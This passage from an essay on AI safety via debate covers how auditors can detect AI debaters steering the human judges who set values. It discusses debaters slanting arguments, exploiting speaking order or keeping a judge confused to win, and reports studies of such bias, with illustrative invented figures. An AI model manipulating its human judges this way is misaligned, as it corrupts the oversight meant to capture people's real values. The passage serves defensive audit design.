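The last step is to ask the official the same questions again later, before she knows how the programme has turned out. No experiment has established how long to wait. A forced delay of seconds did not help the philosophers who judged trolley cases. The chatbots' influence on Lyu and colleagues' participants had partly faded after two weeks, and the effect on Weddell's students was gone after three, so two or three weeks is a sensible minimum when the decision can wait. The auditor should also ask for her reasons, because she may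 simply remember her earlier answers.

### What counsellors have learned about steering

Counsellors face the same problem in motivational interviewing, a method for helping people who are unsure about changing their behaviour. One of its principles is to "develop discrepancy". For example, a counsellor might help a heavy drinker notice that his drinking conflicts with his wish to be a reliable father. Markland, Ryan and colleagues (2005) explain that the method is intentionally directive and that the counsellor usually has a particular resolution in mind. The counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change and tries not to draw out reasons against it.

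William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed motivational interviewing, argue that it can work only if the change is in some way consistent with the client's own goals or values. Someone could similarly defend a debater by saying that it can only bring out what the judge already cares about. Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, find Miller and Rollnick's claim implausible. They think a counsellor may influence behaviour by reinforcing any remark in favour of an outcome, whether or not it reflects the client's core values. Reinforcing remarks selectively can also make good reasons against the outcome seem less important than they are.

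Black and Forsberg do not think a counsellor's good intentions are enough to make motivational interviewing ethical. They imagine a cancer specialist who sincerely believes another round of chemotherapy would be best for a patient, even though there are many reasons against it from the patient's own point of view. They conclude that nothing within the method guarantees ethical use, so someone has to assess each application from outside it. Miller and Rollnick, who developed the method, say it would be unethical to use it to sell a product or fill private treatment beds. An AI debater rewarded for winning the judge's verdict has the same incentive as a salesperson, so the case for outside checks is stronger for debate than for counselling.

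Sometimes a counsellor should not steer a client. In *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, Miller (2012) gives the example of a client deciding whether to have children. He calls deliberate neutrality in such cases *equipoise* and warns that people can lose it without noticing. The psychologist Charles Truax analysed transcripts of sessions by Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy, and found that Rogers responded selectively to certain kinds of statement, although Rogers denied doing so.

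Miller's remedy is a *decisional balance*, in which the counsellor takes equal care with the reasons for and against when asking questions, affirming, repeating back and summarising. An auditor can count the same things in a debate transcript. If the debaters put six questions to the official about why young people matter and one about why equal treatment does, she will have produced far more arguments for one commitment than for the other. Miller points out that people who argue for a position without obvious pressure tend to move towards it.

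Neutrality can also do harm. *Motivational Interviewing to Improve the Uptake of Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a review of trials, suggests that exploring both sides may have strengthened some people's reluctance to be screened. Miller recommends a test by his colleague Terri Moyers for deciding when neutrality is wrong. The counsellor imagines a waitress who works ten hours a day and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, and considers whether she would accept that the counsellor has no opinion. She might if the client is thinking about having children, but probably not if the client drives drunk.

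The health official's two programmes are both defensible, so a designer has good reason to stay neutral between them. But if a judge were committed to hiring only people of his own race, a designer could reasonably want the debate to change his mind. The designer should then tell the judge about that aim, because the six steps would otherwise make the debate seem neutral.

### Measuring how far the debaters move judges

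Even a careful procedure may leave one debater with too much influence, and an auditor can measure this by comparing groups. Suppose 300 health officials all hold the three commitments, and the auditor randomly assigns 100 to each of three groups. The first group hears the debater for programme A first, the second hears the debater for programme B first, and the third reads the list of repairs in random order and hears no debater. The figures below are invented.

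| Group | Officials who drop "young first" |
|---|---|
| A's debater speaks first | 62 of 100 |
| B's debater speaks first | 38 of 100 |
| No debater | 50 of 100 |

The gap between the first two groups is 24 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 100) ≈ 0.069,

and 1.96 times that is about 13 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 37. Chance alone is unlikely to have produced the gap. Both groups heard the same two debaters, so on these figures the order of speaking affects which value many officials give up.

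The auditor needs the third group because the gap doesn't show where the officials would have ended up on their own. If 50 officials in that group drop "young first" without hearing a debater, speaking first moves the result by about 12 points in either debater's favour. If 60 do, the debate barely changes the result when A's debater opens and moves it by 22 points when B's does. With 100 officials in each group, a 12-point difference from the third group has an interval from about −2 to 26, so the auditor couldn't be confident it was real. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 265 officials in each group.

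Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used a similar design on questions with known answers. Each of 369 people read one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers slanted the presentation of the side accusing the real culprit in some debates, the side accusing an innocent suspect in others, and neither side in a baseline set. Slanting moved verdicts towards the slanted side by 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). This figure is half the difference between slanting one side and slanting the other, so the comparable figure for the health officials is 12 points. An auditor comparing two groups would need about 130 judges in each to detect an effect as small as 8.6 points.

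Liu and colleagues kept only those slanted debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average slant may have less effect. But their results suggest that an auditor cannot just ask judges whether a debater influenced them. Only 30% of the people who read a slanted debate could say afterwards which side it favoured. Those people chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

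The same experiment gives weaker evidence about speaking order. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This suggests that human judges favour the first speaker, whereas the AI judges in the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues favoured the second. However, the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, and the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. An auditor can avoid this problem by running every question in both orders.

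### What a gap near zero would prove

If the gap between the first two groups were close to zero, the auditor could conclude that speaking order made little difference on this question with these debaters. But if 50 officials in each group dropped "young first", the interval would still run from about −14 to 14 points, so the auditor could have missed a moderate effect.

The debate could have changed the officials' values even if the gap is small. Suppose that 70 of 100 officials drop "young first" in both orders, but only 40 of 100 do in the group without debaters. The gap is zero, yet the debate has moved the result by 30 points. Programme A's debater may have given the officials a good reason they hadn't considered, or may have told a more moving story. The auditor can't tell which from the numbers alone, and would have to read the transcripts and apply the tests for manipulation.

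Even if the totals are equal in all three groups, the debates could still have influenced individual officials. One debater may have talked ten officials out of "young first" while the other talked ten different officials into keeping it. The auditor can partly check for this by comparing each person's final answers with the record from step 1 to see whether individuals changed their minds more often after a debate than after reading the list.

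### Adding a conflict that does not exist

Some judges give way to anyone who challenges them. The auditor can find out how many by including a fake conflict. For example, a debater could tell the judges that "patients should decide about their own treatment" contradicts "doctors should say which treatment they recommend". A doctor can recommend a treatment and still let the patient decide, so no judge needs to give up either view.

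Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80 of 100 officials revise a commitment after the real conflict and 30 of 100 after the fake one. As many as 30 of the 80 may have changed their minds only because someone told them they were inconsistent. If 75 had revised a commitment after the fake conflict, the revisions after the real one would be almost worthless as evidence of what the officials value.

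Control axioms served a similar purpose in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiments, although those rules really did conflict with people's choices. They also mixed in meaningless rules so that participants were less likely to notice that some rules were opposites. An auditor should likewise hide the fake conflict among real ones. This deceives the judges, who may trust the process less when they find out. The auditor can ask them beforehand to agree that one of the challenges may be false, and must tell them afterwards which one it was. If a judge revised a value because of the fake conflict, nobody should pass the revised value on to an AI system as something the judge believes.

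### One judge or several

Other people can't vote on what the widower wants for his children, but the health official acts for the public, so a health service could reasonably ask several people to judge in her case.

When a debate has several judges, they should vote before they discuss it. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In panels of three identical AI judges, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, while those in the majority did so 5.1% of the time. People might conform less readily than the AI judges did, and the questions were factual. On a question of values, discussion could still help if one judge has noticed a repair that the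 others missed. The judges could vote, exchange repairs without revealing their votes, and then vote again.

Randomizing the speaking order is better than fixing it when many judges hear the same question, because neither debater benefits overall. It helps less with a single judge, who still hears one debater first. Simultaneous opening statements reduce this problem, but the judge still has to read one before the other.

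When judges split, the auditor should first check whether the split follows speaking order. If most judges who heard A's debater first chose programme A and most of the others chose B, the split is weak evidence about their values. If it instead follows the commitments and confidence they recorded in step 1, they probably disagree about what matters. Averaging their principles would then produce a position that none of them holds. The health service should publish the split and decide by its usual rule, such as a majority vote.

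### Acting when the conflict remains

A judge who leaves a conflict unresolved may still have to make a decision. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell expect some disagreement and uncertainty about values to remain even after ideal reflection. They count an AI system as aligned if it recognises what it doesn't know and chooses actions that work however the uncertainty is resolved. The health official can similarly treat each repair as one possible account of her values and look for a programme acceptable under all of them.

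Suppose a third programme, C, costs the same as the other two and would prevent 90 deaths among people aged about 50, who would each live another 30 years.

| Programme | Deaths prevented | Life-years gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 800 |
| B | 60 | 3,000 |
| C | 90 | 2,700 |

She can choose C without knowing which repair is right. It achieves 90% of the best result whether she counts deaths or life-years. If she gives up "weight decides" instead, she has to judge whether C goes far enough for the youngest patients, but it prevents many more deaths than B and helps younger people than A does.

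Choosing C means preventing ten fewer deaths than A would. The judge also has to decide how far below the best result a programme can fall and still be acceptable, which is another question about her values. She could instead give each repair a probability and choose the programme with the highest average score, but she would first need to know how many life-years are worth one death prevented, which is part of what she can't decide. Debaters committed to A and B have no reason to mention C, so the designer should ask before the debate whether such an option exists.

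If no option is acceptable under every repair to her values, the judge can wait. Irving and Askell think inaction is usually a safe fallback for long-term decisions about AI, but not for every kind of decision. In their example, a driver whose brakes have failed has to quickly steer left or right around an obstacle, even if unsure which is better.

The official's position is somewhere in between. Suppose C is not available, the figures for A and B are for one year, and she leans towards B. A month's delay would lead to about five deaths that B would have prevented. If more thought led her to count deaths equally and switch to A, she would prevent about 37 more deaths over the remaining eleven months than she would with B. Judged by deaths alone, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of such a switch is above about one in seven. If her choice will stand for ten years, that threshold falls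 to about one in 80, because the benefit of switching would last much longer.

Waiting may also favour one of the debaters. In the councillor's debate, the shelter stays closed while she is undecided, which is what the debater opposing it wants. That debater can succeed by keeping her confused, even if it can't persuade her to keep her promise. The designer should therefore decide before the debate what will happen if she reaches no conclusion. Perhaps the shelter would open for one winter and she would be asked again in the spring.
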